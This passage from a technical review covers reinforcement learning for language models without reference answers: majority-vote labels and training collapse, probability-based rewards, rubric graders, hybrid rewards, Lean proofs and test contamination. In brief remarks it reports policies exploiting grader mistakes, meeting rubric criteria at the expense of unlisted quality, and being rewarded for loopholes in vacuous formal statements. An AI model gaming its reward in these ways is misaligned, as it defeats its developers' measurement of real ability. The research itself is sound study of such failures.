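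After 80 passes through the 30 questions, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, averaged over 16 responses per question, a gain of about eight questions. In separate runs on other tests, the same model improved from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, while a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

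The model practised on the test's own questions, so these scores are not comparable with scores on unseen problems. However, it had no answers to memorise, and practising on one mathematics test also raised its scores on the others.

### Wrong labels with mostly correct rewards

At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. This was because the wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's responses on average, so when the majority answer was wrong, most of the wrong responses did not match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

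Suppose there are 100 problems with 16 responses each. The majority label is right on 37 problems, so every reward on those problems is right. On each of the other 63, two responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 14 give 14 different wrong answers, so only the two that agree get an incorrect reward.

| Majority label | Problems | Rewards given | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 37 | 592 | 592 |
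| Wrong | 63 | 1,008 | 882 |
| Total | 100 | 1,600 | 1,474 (92%) |

The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because the base model was right about 13% of the time. A checker that rejected every response would give the correct reward about 87% of the time and teach the policy nothing. The share of rewarded responses that are correct matters more. In the example, if four of the 16 responses match each right label, that share is 54% (148 of 274). On each of the 63 other problems, GRPO gives the two wrong answers that match the label an advantage of +2.65.

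Zuo and colleagues attribute the model's large improvement to the repeated voting, and a comparison by He and colleagues supports this. A vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 50.8% of problems, while the trained model was right on 68.1% in single attempts. Training must therefore have done more than teach the model to give its original majority answers. (He and colleagues label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those reported for AMC.) The errors may also have partly cancelled out, because wrong labels on different problems often have little in common, whereas correct ones may reward the same skills repeatedly.

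Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle ones. If mathematical difficulty were the obstacle, it should have done better on the easiest. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many may have hit the 3,072-token limit before finishing. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of the problems. On the hardest level, the score rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

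### Sharpening

A policy trained on its own votes becomes more likely to give the answers it already favours, an effect researchers call *sharpening*. Ding (2026) solves a simple case exactly in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. A problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. Three responses are sampled from the policy, and those in the majority earn a reward of 1.

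Training changes the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the policy favours A. The basic policy-gradient rule, without GRPO's subtraction of the mean, changes z by the following amounts per unit of learning rate.

| Three responses | Probability | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| All A | p³ | +(1 − p) |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | +⅔(1 − p) |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| All B | (1 − p)³ | −p |

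On average the two middle rows cancel, since each contributes 2p²(1 − p)² in opposite directions. The other two leave an average drift of

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If p is 0.6, the drift is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048, so A becomes more likely. If p is 0.4, the drift is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048, so A becomes less likely. The drift does not depend on which answer is correct. If A is correct, training helps the policy with p = 0.6 and harms the one with p = 0.4, whereas a reference answer of A would push both towards A with an average drift of p(1 − p) = +0.24. GRPO's drift has the same form, multiplied by √2.

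Taking more votes does not help a policy that favours the wrong answer. If there are two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 40% of the time, a majority vote over three samples is right 35% of the time, and one over 101 samples only about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a kind of label error that generally requires external supervision to identify or correct.

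He et al. proved that, if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. They also observed this sharpening in practice when they used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident, whether right or wrong.

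Training on one problem can still correct the answer to another. In a further experiment, the team trained on six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and the answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But the same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so they were unusually easy to correct and are weak evidence about problems in general.

### Improvement followed by collapse

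He and colleagues tested this at scale by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the real answers on three competition tests. Then the scores fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because the model's sampled answers to a problem increasingly matched each other but were wrong.

The team compared five intrinsic rewards and, for each, varied the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

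The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of token probabilities made the policy's responses too short, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards based on average entropy led the policy to repeat predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

He et al. describe this rise and fall as universal, but their own results don't fully support that. Self-certainty stayed stable however many responses they sampled, though it brought little improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout a majority-vote run. The share of correct rewards had fallen to almost zero by step 200 for a plain Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and by step 40 for a Llama base model.

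The team trained the model on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on subsets of 512 or more. The team repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The threshold for collapse in this model is therefore between 128 and 512 problems, at least for training of that length.

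This helps to explain the AIME result, since 30 questions is well below the threshold. MATH-500 is close to the threshold, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it, or about 5,000 visits to problems, compared with 19,200 in the 600-step runs.

Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels was correct, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. The improvement must have come from something other than correct labels, perhaps better presentation of answers.

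They also propose using collapse as a measurement. The *model collapse step* is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with those from the real answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with answers, and the measurement used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training runs. But three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four after more than 110, so the result may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The team says that the method needs no reference answers, but this is true only of the training, because the 1% criterion compares the rewards with correct ones.

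### Why more problems make collapse likelier

Sharpening explains why a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer to one problem, but not why adding problems should make training less stable. In the worst cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem, although it initially preferred different answers to different problems.

Ding attributes this to parameters that many problems share. Changing such a parameter might make the model favour short answers or a particular number, whatever the question. In Ding's model, problem i has the log-odds

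zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. Suppose half the problems favour A and half favour B. Random sampling moves v slightly towards A. As long as the policy gives its favourite answer less than about 79% of the time, the drift F grows with confidence. The small shift therefore strengthens the pull on problems that favour A and weakens it on those that favour B, so v moves further towards A.

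Two processes now compete. Each problem is becoming surer of its own answer, which eventually protects it from the common shift. But with N problems, a given uᵢ changes only when its problem comes up, so this takes time proportional to N. The shared parameter changes at every step and grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shared shift more time to grow before the individual preferences settle. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

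N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random shift, a is the initial confidence (the size of the log-odds), F(a) is the drift at that confidence, and F\* = 0.096 is the largest possible drift. Doubling λ cuts N_c to about a quarter.

Ding tested the formula in simulations with λ = 0.1. The second column below uses the fitted value 2.64 in place of ln(1/δ).

| Initial probability of the favoured answer | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulations |
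|---|---|---|
| 54% | 160 | 189 |
| 62% | 510 | 536 |
| 75% | 10,300 | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse | No collapse |

The constant was fitted to simulations of this kind, so the table tests how N_c changes with confidence, not the absolute size of N_c. The value 536 also doesn't explain why Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed with 512 problems, because Ding chose λ and nobody has measured its equivalent in that model.

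A harder test used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with answers, it continued with majority votes alone. Some of the theory's predictions held up well:

- When Ding changed the network's output so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, none of 168 runs collapsed.
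- When Ding added a strong shared influence back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.
- In the ordinary network, collapse became more common with more training problems and with less initial confidence.

But the theory could not reliably predict whether a particular network would collapse. Simulations based on measurements of the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. For one confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason for the theory's errors is that it treats the influence of problems on one another as fixed, when it changes during training. But that change was small in the confident network, so its collapses remain largely unexplained.

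The theory also suggests fixing this with a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems. In the Transformer, a large enough bonus stopped the policy from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the policy adopted a different arbitrary rule that produced balanced answers.

Ding did not test pretrained language models, and the theory is still only loosely connected to them. Less confident base models tend to collapse sooner, as the theory predicts. In theory, larger groups of responses should also raise N_c, but He and colleagues saw collapse within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and none in a full pass with eight or fewer. These results may be compatible with the theory, since it concerns whether a run collapses and the experiments measured how soon. But they provide no evidence that larger groups are safer in practice.

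### Buying some of the answers

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majority labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models on DAPO-17k using majority votes as labels, and performance rose and then fell, as usual. When they removed every problem with a wrong label, training remained stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels are to blame, and if they are, correcting some of them should help. But the researchers needed the real answers to all the problems to know which labels were wrong.

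Buying answers to a random fifth of the problems barely helped, so the team looked for the problems where an answer would change the update most. They measured this as the distance between the group's advantages under the real answer and under the majority label,

s = √Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is the advantage of response i with the real answer and Ãᵢ its advantage with the label. For the marble problem s is 5.0, because two correct responses change from punished to rewarded. If four of the eight responses had agreed on 15 and none had been correct, s would be only 2.8, since the real answer would cancel a bad update without providing a good one. If the majority is right, s is zero.

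Nobody can compute s before buying the answer. The team's method, CARE, therefore estimates it.

1. A small classifier predicts whether each majority label is right, using the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the labels it trusts most and reduces their weight according to its doubts.
2. A second classifier estimates s for the remaining problems, and CARE buys answers where the estimate is highest, up to 20% of all problems.
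3. CARE drops the rest from the update.
4. The bought answers then serve as training examples for both classifiers.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Votes only | Votes and a random 20% of answers | CARE with 20% of answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

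With a fifth of the answers, CARE brought the 8B model within one point of its score when trained with all of them. The 4B model remained four points behind, so using a fifth of the answers does not always work nearly as well as using them all.

Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping problems. Wang and colleagues also tried using the true value of s to choose which answers to buy, while keeping majority labels for everything else. Even with this better information, the 8B model scored 39.5, four points below its score with CARE. The simpler methods, including random choice, also did better with the bought answers alone than with majority-labelled problems added. The 4B model did best when CARE kept majority labels for 25% of problems and discarded about 55%.

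### Checking the vote or changing it

It is sometimes easier to get outside information from a tool than from a person. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight in the vote to responses that a tool supports. For the marble problem, a short program could list every possible pair and count the different ones. If each response that agreed with the program counted three times, the two 7s would have six votes and the four 15s would have four. But the program has to represent the problem correctly. One that treated the yellow marbles as distinct would return 15 and reinforce the mistake.

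A formal proof would be stronger evidence. A team could translate the question and its majority answer into a formal statement and use the problem only if a model finds a proof that a proof checker accepts. He et al. point out that a checker such as Lean takes seconds and does not become less reliable as the policy improves. An accepted proof guarantees only the formal statement, so a wrong answer could still pass if the translation is bad. The model may also fail to prove a correct answer, so this filter would lose hard problems first.

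Other methods try to get better labels from the model alone. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes two votes, the first over answers from the policy and the second over answers from a copy temporarily altered to make the policy's most confident choices less likely. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁). Suppose the answer 15 gets 4/8 of the first vote and 1/8 of the second, while 7 gets 2/8 and 3/8. The means are 0.2 and 0.3, so 7 becomes the label. This works only if the alteration favours the correct answer over the wrong one.

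Du and colleagues trained on about 14,000 problems and averaged scores over eight tests. For Qwen3-8B-Base, their method scored 50.9, an ordinary majority vote scored 50.2, and training with real answers scored 53.5. The gain was larger for a small Llama model, from 27.8 to 31.4, close to the 31.5 from training with real answers.

In *SpeCal*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the labels unchanged but weight each response according to whether its internal activations resemble those of other responses to the same problem. They report an average gain of 2.7 points on mathematics tests over the best earlier methods that use no reference answers. Because SpeCal does not change the rewards, it can weaken the effect of a wrong majority answer but cannot replace it with the right one.

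*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using the full distribution of answers, because reducing it to one label discards information and the most common answer is not always correct. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, the model compares a representative solution for each answer and chooses the most plausible. Both approaches could recover a correct minority answer, but they still rely on the model that produced the wrong majority.

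### When to exclude unlabelled problems

A program can check some problems without a stored answer, so the premise is false for them. In the number game Countdown, for example, the player might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7. A program can confirm that 3 × 5 + 7 equals 22 and uses each number once. Programs can also check the path-finding tasks in ReSyn without a stored answer, and can test many integrals numerically. A filter that keeps only problems with a reference answer would discard all of these, even though their rewards are as reliable as any.

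For problems whose answers can't be checked, the case for exclusion depends mainly on how many there are and how long training lasts. It is strong for a long run on thousands of problems, especially if the policy's most common answer is often wrong. A team that already has answers for a fifth of its problems would probably do better to train on those alone than to add the rest with majority-vote labels, as Wang and colleagues' simpler methods did.

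The case for excluding these problems is weak when training is brief and uses a hundred or so problems, because majority voting has often produced large gains in such runs and seldom caused collapse. It is also weak when a team can identify the labels most likely to be right. Removing the majority-labelled problems from CARE lowered the scores of all three Qwen3 models, so the trusted labels helped.

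A team still needs some real answers to know when to stop training. The majority-vote reward keeps rising as accuracy falls, so the team can't use it to detect collapse. Testing the model every few dozen steps on a small set of labelled problems kept out of training would show the decline and let the team return to an earlier version.

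## Proofs and other answers a rule cannot check

Some problems have a good written solution but no short answer that a program can check. Proofs are the clearest example, and Albalak and colleagues' filter for them matched 40,509 items. Scientific explanations and medical advice have the same difficulty. Unlike unlabelled problems, these come with a solution, but there is no simple way to tell whether a differently worded one is also right.

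A team can still train a model to imitate written solutions. But a finished proof rarely records how its author found it, so imitation gives the model little practice in finding proofs. Reinforcement learning would let the model try out its own reasoning, if something other than a rule could supply the reward.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the checker with the policy's own probabilities, in a method called VeriFree.

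1. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x and stops before giving an answer.
2. A program inserts the reference answer y\* after the reasoning.
3. The policy computes how probable y\* was at that point. This takes one pass through the model, because it doesn't have to generate any text.
4. That probability is the reward.
5. The update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also makes y\* more likely after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward.

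The objective is the average reward over the policy's reasoning:

J = E[π(y\* | x, z)], with z drawn from π(· | x)

Suppose the policy reasons about the marble problem three times, and its probability of then answering "7" is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. VeriFree uses these probabilities as rewards and subtracts from each the mean of the other two, which gives advantages of +0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. With an ordinary checker, the policy would have to write an answer each time, and the second attempt would earn a full reward one time in five. The two methods have the same objective if only one wording is correct, but VeriFree's updates vary less because they don't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

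Most answers can be correctly worded in more than one way. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their mathematics data, scores rose slightly. Multiple correct answers are a much bigger problem for proofs. One proof that two odd numbers have an even sum writes them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them. Another pairs off the objects in each of two odd piles, then pairs the two left over. If the first proof is the reference answer, good reasoning towards the second makes the text of the first less likely, so it earns a low reward.

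Length is another obstacle, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. A 100-token proof whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from VeriFree when it initially gives the reference answer almost no probability. Zhou and colleagues used only reference answers shorter than seven tokens, so they did not test the method on proofs.

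Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averaged the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In their example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The second product is five times the first, but the means are close, at 0.54 and 0.55. The method then subtracts the reference answer's score without any reasoning, so that the policy gets no reward for answers it could have predicted anyway. Training with the product instead of the mean lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

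The table compares both methods with training that used a checker. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the general average combines it with three other tests.

| Method and test | Model | Untrained | With a checker | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| VeriFree, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
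| RLPR, general average | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
| RLPR, general average | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |

The VeriFree comparisons used a trained model as the checker, and the RLPR comparisons used a set of rules. Yu and colleagues had people judge responses to 50 general questions and measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one. The rules did so 61% of the time, barely better than chance. Gupta and Joshi put the figure for the probability reward at about 90%.

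VeriFree lost its advantage when another laboratory tested it. Yu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 52.6 on the general tests, compared with 54.8 for a method with a trained checker. All these tests have fairly short answers, so they are good evidence for using awkwardly worded answers but weak evidence about proofs.

### Training on 58,088 proofs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, did train on proofs. They extracted 58,088 from NuminaMath and kept about a tenth for testing. Their method, JEPO, uses the logarithm of the reference's probability, which stays usable when the probability itself is close to zero. It relies on the inequality

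log π(y\* | x) = log E[π(y\* | x, z)] ≥ E[log π(y\* | x, z)]

The team wants to raise the left side, the overall probability of the reference proof. The right side is easier to estimate from samples but can be much lower. Suppose two pieces of reasoning give a proof log-probabilities of −40 and −60. Their average is −50, but averaging the probabilities first and then taking the logarithm gives −40.7, because nearly all of the average probability comes from the better attempt. The full version of JEPO uses this second calculation with four attempts, and it did better on MATH than averaging the logarithms.

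JEPO also trains the policy directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning, and unlike VeriFree, it does this no matter how poor the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues object that if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference is 6, the model learns to write 6 after an argument for 7. In line with this objection, Tang, Wang and colleagues found that a low weight on this imitation term worked best for short answers, but proofs needed a weight about a hundred times higher. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is often only an outline, so the model must still learn to write the proof itself.

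JEPO did better than plain imitation of the same training proofs in Llama 3.1 models with both 8 and 70 billion parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to unseen reference proofs, and their final results were also better. Removing JEPO's imitation term slowed learning and worsened the final result.

This is a real gain over the imitation baseline, but it is not evidence that the models prove more theorems. Tang, Wang and colleagues did not grade any generated proofs, because they thought long answers were too hard for even the best models of the time to assess. A model could give the reference proofs a higher probability just by learning their style and vocabulary. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that may reduce this problem by giving more weight to the reference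 tokens whose probability varies most between responses. Stock phrases that are easy to predict after any reasoning then count for little.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. For example, a rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen with a stomach ulcer might give five points for advising against it, three for explaining the risk of bleeding and two for suggesting that the patient ask about alternatives. Training with a rubric has four steps.

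1. A person or a model writes a rubric for each question, with the reference text as a guide if there is one.
2. The policy writes a group of responses.
3. A grading model decides which criteria each response meets.
4. The share of points becomes the reward. A response that meets the first and last criteria here earns 0.7.

Grading with a rubric can reward a correct answer that shares no wording with the reference. But the reward then depends on both the rubric and the grader, and graders make mistakes that a policy may learn to exploit.

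The reference text is useful even though nobody compares responses with it directly, because a rubric writer who hasn't seen a good answer can easily leave out the point that matters most. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics by physicians, Gupta and Joshi report that a policy scored 35.9 when the writer of its training rubrics had reference answers and 32.0 when the writer did not.

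The reference does not have to come from an expert. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesised its own reference answer and wrote a rubric from it. Training with these rubrics did about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics on two of three models. On all three, it also did better than asking a model directly whether a response matched the synthesised answer. The two results are compatible, since in both cases having an answer before writing the rubric helped.

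A better grader cannot fix a bad rubric. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong grader scored a policy against rubrics during training, but judges who did not see the rubrics preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had apparently learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubrics omitted.

By 2026, developers were using graders of this kind to train models on proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B marking each attempt against a grading scheme. The team rejected Qwen3 models of comparable size because they could not reliably apply every scheme. It chose the smaller GPT-OSS model partly for speed, since a slow grader slows the whole training run.

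People still grade some proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a report on training Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, thanks five people for helping to grade proofs. In October 2026, when *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compared several model graders, researchers were still studying how far such graders could replace people.

### Combining a rule with a graded score

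Reward models recognise many correct answers that rules reject, but they also accept more wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined the two by letting the rule sort the responses and the reward model rank them within each pile:

reward = −α + 2αs if the rule rejects the response
reward = 1 − β + 2βs if the rule accepts it

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among responses with the same verdict. With α and β at 0.1, rejected responses earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. An accepted response therefore always earns more than a rejected one, even if the reward model scored the rejected one much higher.

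The method makes the most difference when the rule rejects every response, because the rule alone would then produce no update. Suppose the reward model gives four rejected responses scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their rewards are −0.10, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.10, and ordinary GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the narrow range of the rewards, so the reward model fully controls the update for such a group. This helps if the top response is a correct answer that the rule could not parse, but does harm if all four are wrong and the reward model scores the most plausible mistake highest.

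Tao and colleagues trained on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set had answers that a rule could check, one had final answers (rather than proofs) in formats that are hard to check, and one had 1,000 problems of each kind. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores on four tests that a rule can check and on two that GPT-4o graded. After initial imitation training, but before training on any of these sets, the model had averaged 48.2 on the first four tests and 47.1 on the other two.

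| Training problems | Reward | Rule-checked tests | Model-graded tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Hybrid | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Hybrid | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Rule | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
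| Mixed | Hybrid | 58.8 | 64.1 |

The hybrid reward gave the best averages in every setting, and again with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. For Qwen, though, its lead was smallest after training on the hard-to-check problems, where it should have helped most. Much of its value may come from using groups of answers that would otherwise all get the same reward. The reward-model runs on the hard and mixed sets have identical scores on all four rule-checked tests, which looks like a copying error.

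Tang, Wang and colleagues combined rewards differently. They used about 22,000 NuminaMath problems, at least 40% of which their rule-based checker could not handle. If the checker rewarded any response to a problem, they trained on that reward. Otherwise they used JEPO. When another model helped to grade the test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did slightly better than one trained with the checker alone, mainly on problems that rules could not check.

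### Formal proofs

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The policy receives a formal statement of a theorem and writes a proof in code. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows. The reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) extends this checking to the steps within a proof.

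This reward needs no reference proof and accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so it avoids the main weakness of probability rewards. But, as with majority answers translated into Lean, an accepted proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may not express the intended problem. For example, any claim about all whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because no such numbers exist.

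Such faults occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including vacuously true statements and unprovable ones. Training on an unprovable statement wastes computation, as an inactive wrong key does. Training on one that is too easy can reward the policy for finding the loophole.

Training can work despite translation errors. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that translated the policy's majority answers into Lean and rewarded them only if a proof succeeded. Its verdicts had a precision of 84.5%, far below that of rule-based checkers. But three models trained this way did about as well across nine tests as models trained with real answers, in one case averaging 35.40 against 35.56. However, these problems had short answers. To use Lean on NuminaMath's 58,088 proofs, a team would have to translate each theorem into a faithful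 formal statement, and many informal theorems are harder to translate than a numerical answer.

### Carrying over from checkable problems

Excluding proofs and long answers from training would do little harm if practice on checkable problems also made a model better at the excluded ones. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on its reasoning model, ByteDance claims that the model's reasoning ability comes mainly from problems with definite answers and generalises to problems without them.

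The report gives two pieces of evidence. The model scored 77.3% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, which ByteDance attributes largely to mathematical training rather than extra science data. Human raters also favoured it over DeepSeek-R1 by 8% on tasks such as creative writing. Neither result isolates the effect. The training data included physics and chemistry problems, and ByteDance used a separate reward model to train the model on creative writing and similar tasks. DeepSeek-R1 is also a different system, so its lower ratings could have many causes. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the uncheckable tasks.

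Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test. With a rule-based reward, training Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics raised its TheoremQA score from 41.4 to 50.3. Training on general questions outside mathematics raised it to 52.2 with the same kind of reward and to 55.4 with the probability reward. Training on mathematics alone therefore produced almost two thirds of the largest gain, but leaving out the general questions still lowered the score by five points.

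In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on the model-graded tests after hybrid training on easy-to-check problems (66.3) than after hybrid training on hard-to-check ones (56.5). OctoThinker scored higher after training on the hard-to-check problems (34.6, against 32.6 for the easy-to-check ones). Tang, Wang and colleagues found that training with a rule-based checker improved answers to test problems that the checker could not handle.

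The evidence for transfer is therefore fairly good when the new problems still have a definite answer, even if that answer is awkward to compare. None of these experiments measured transfer to proofs, which is more doubtful because a reward for the final answer does not penalize the gaps in reasoning that a grader would mark down in a proof.

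## Test problems in the training set

A team excludes most proofs because it cannot grade them, but it removes test problems so that a test score still measures how well the model handles problems it was not trained on.

Researchers call overlap between training and test problems *contamination*. If a share c of the test problems is also in the training set, the model's score is

score = (1 − c)u + cs

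where u is its accuracy on problems it has not seen and s its accuracy on those it has. The score is therefore too high by c(s − u). If a fifth of the test has leaked and the model solves 60% of new problems and 75% of practised ones, it scores 63%, three points above its real accuracy. Nobody can tell from the 63% alone that this has happened.

Correct answer keys make the distortion larger because the reward then strengthens the exact answers needed on the test. Comparisons also become less reliable, since a training set that contains more of the test can look better than a cleaner one from which the model learns more. Three points is more than the gap between many of the methods that researchers compare.

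### How the MATH splits leak into each other

Test problems can leak into the training set without anyone making an obvious mistake. MATH, for example, circulates with two splits. The original has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and a later one has 12,000 and 500. Either split is sound on its own, but a team may train on the later split and test on the original, in which case 4,500 of the test problems were also in the training set.

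| Training set | Overlap with the original 5,000 test problems | Overlap with MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Later 12,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| All 12,500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 7,500 drawn at random from all 12,500 | about 3,000 | about 300 |

The 12,000-problem training set contains 90% of the original test. If a team drew its own test of 500 problems at random from the original 5,000, about 450 of them would be in that training set. The model that solves 60% of new problems and 75% of those it was trained on would then score 73.5%. The last row describes a team that merges all the problems and splits them again. Its own test would share no problems with its training set, but the training set would contain more than half of MATH-500.

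Test problems can easily get into a training set by mistake because datasets pass from one group to another, and a label such as "MATH" does not show whether a problem comes from the training or test split. For this reason, Albalak and colleagues left NuminaMath's MATH subset out of Big-Math.

Leaving out one subset does not remove every copy of a test problem. When Huang and colleagues traced the origins of open training sets, they found a MATH-500 problem about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta in DeepScaleR's data, among problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level test. The makers of another training set counted at least 100 MATH-500 problems in DeepScaleR's data and nearly 20 in OpenR1, another popular collection.

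### Four ways to find a copy

Teams look for leaked problems in four main ways.

- *Exact matching* compares whole texts. To save time, a program usually compares hashes, short codes that change completely if a single character changes.
- *Shared word sequences*, or n-grams, reveal partial copies. A typical rule flags any training problem that has nine consecutive words in common with a test problem.
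- *Embedding similarity* relies on a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. A team might flag every pair above 0.9.
- *Competition dates* let a team leave out all problems from the contests that a test covers, or test only on contests held after it collected its training data.

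Suppose a contest in March 2026 included this problem: "A baker packs 47 rolls into boxes that hold either 5 or 8 rolls each, and every box is full. How many boxes does the baker use?" The answer is 7, with three small boxes and four large ones. Suppose also that two altered copies of the problem appear in a training set.

- Copy 1 has the same wording, followed by "Give your answer as a whole number." It comes from a file of 2026 contest problems.
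- Copy 2 comes from an undated forum post: "Every box of rolls holds five or eight. If 47 rolls exactly fill a baker's boxes, how many boxes are there?"

| Method | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Misses it | Misses it |
| Nine shared words | Catches it | Misses it |
| Embedding similarity | Catches it | Probably catches it |
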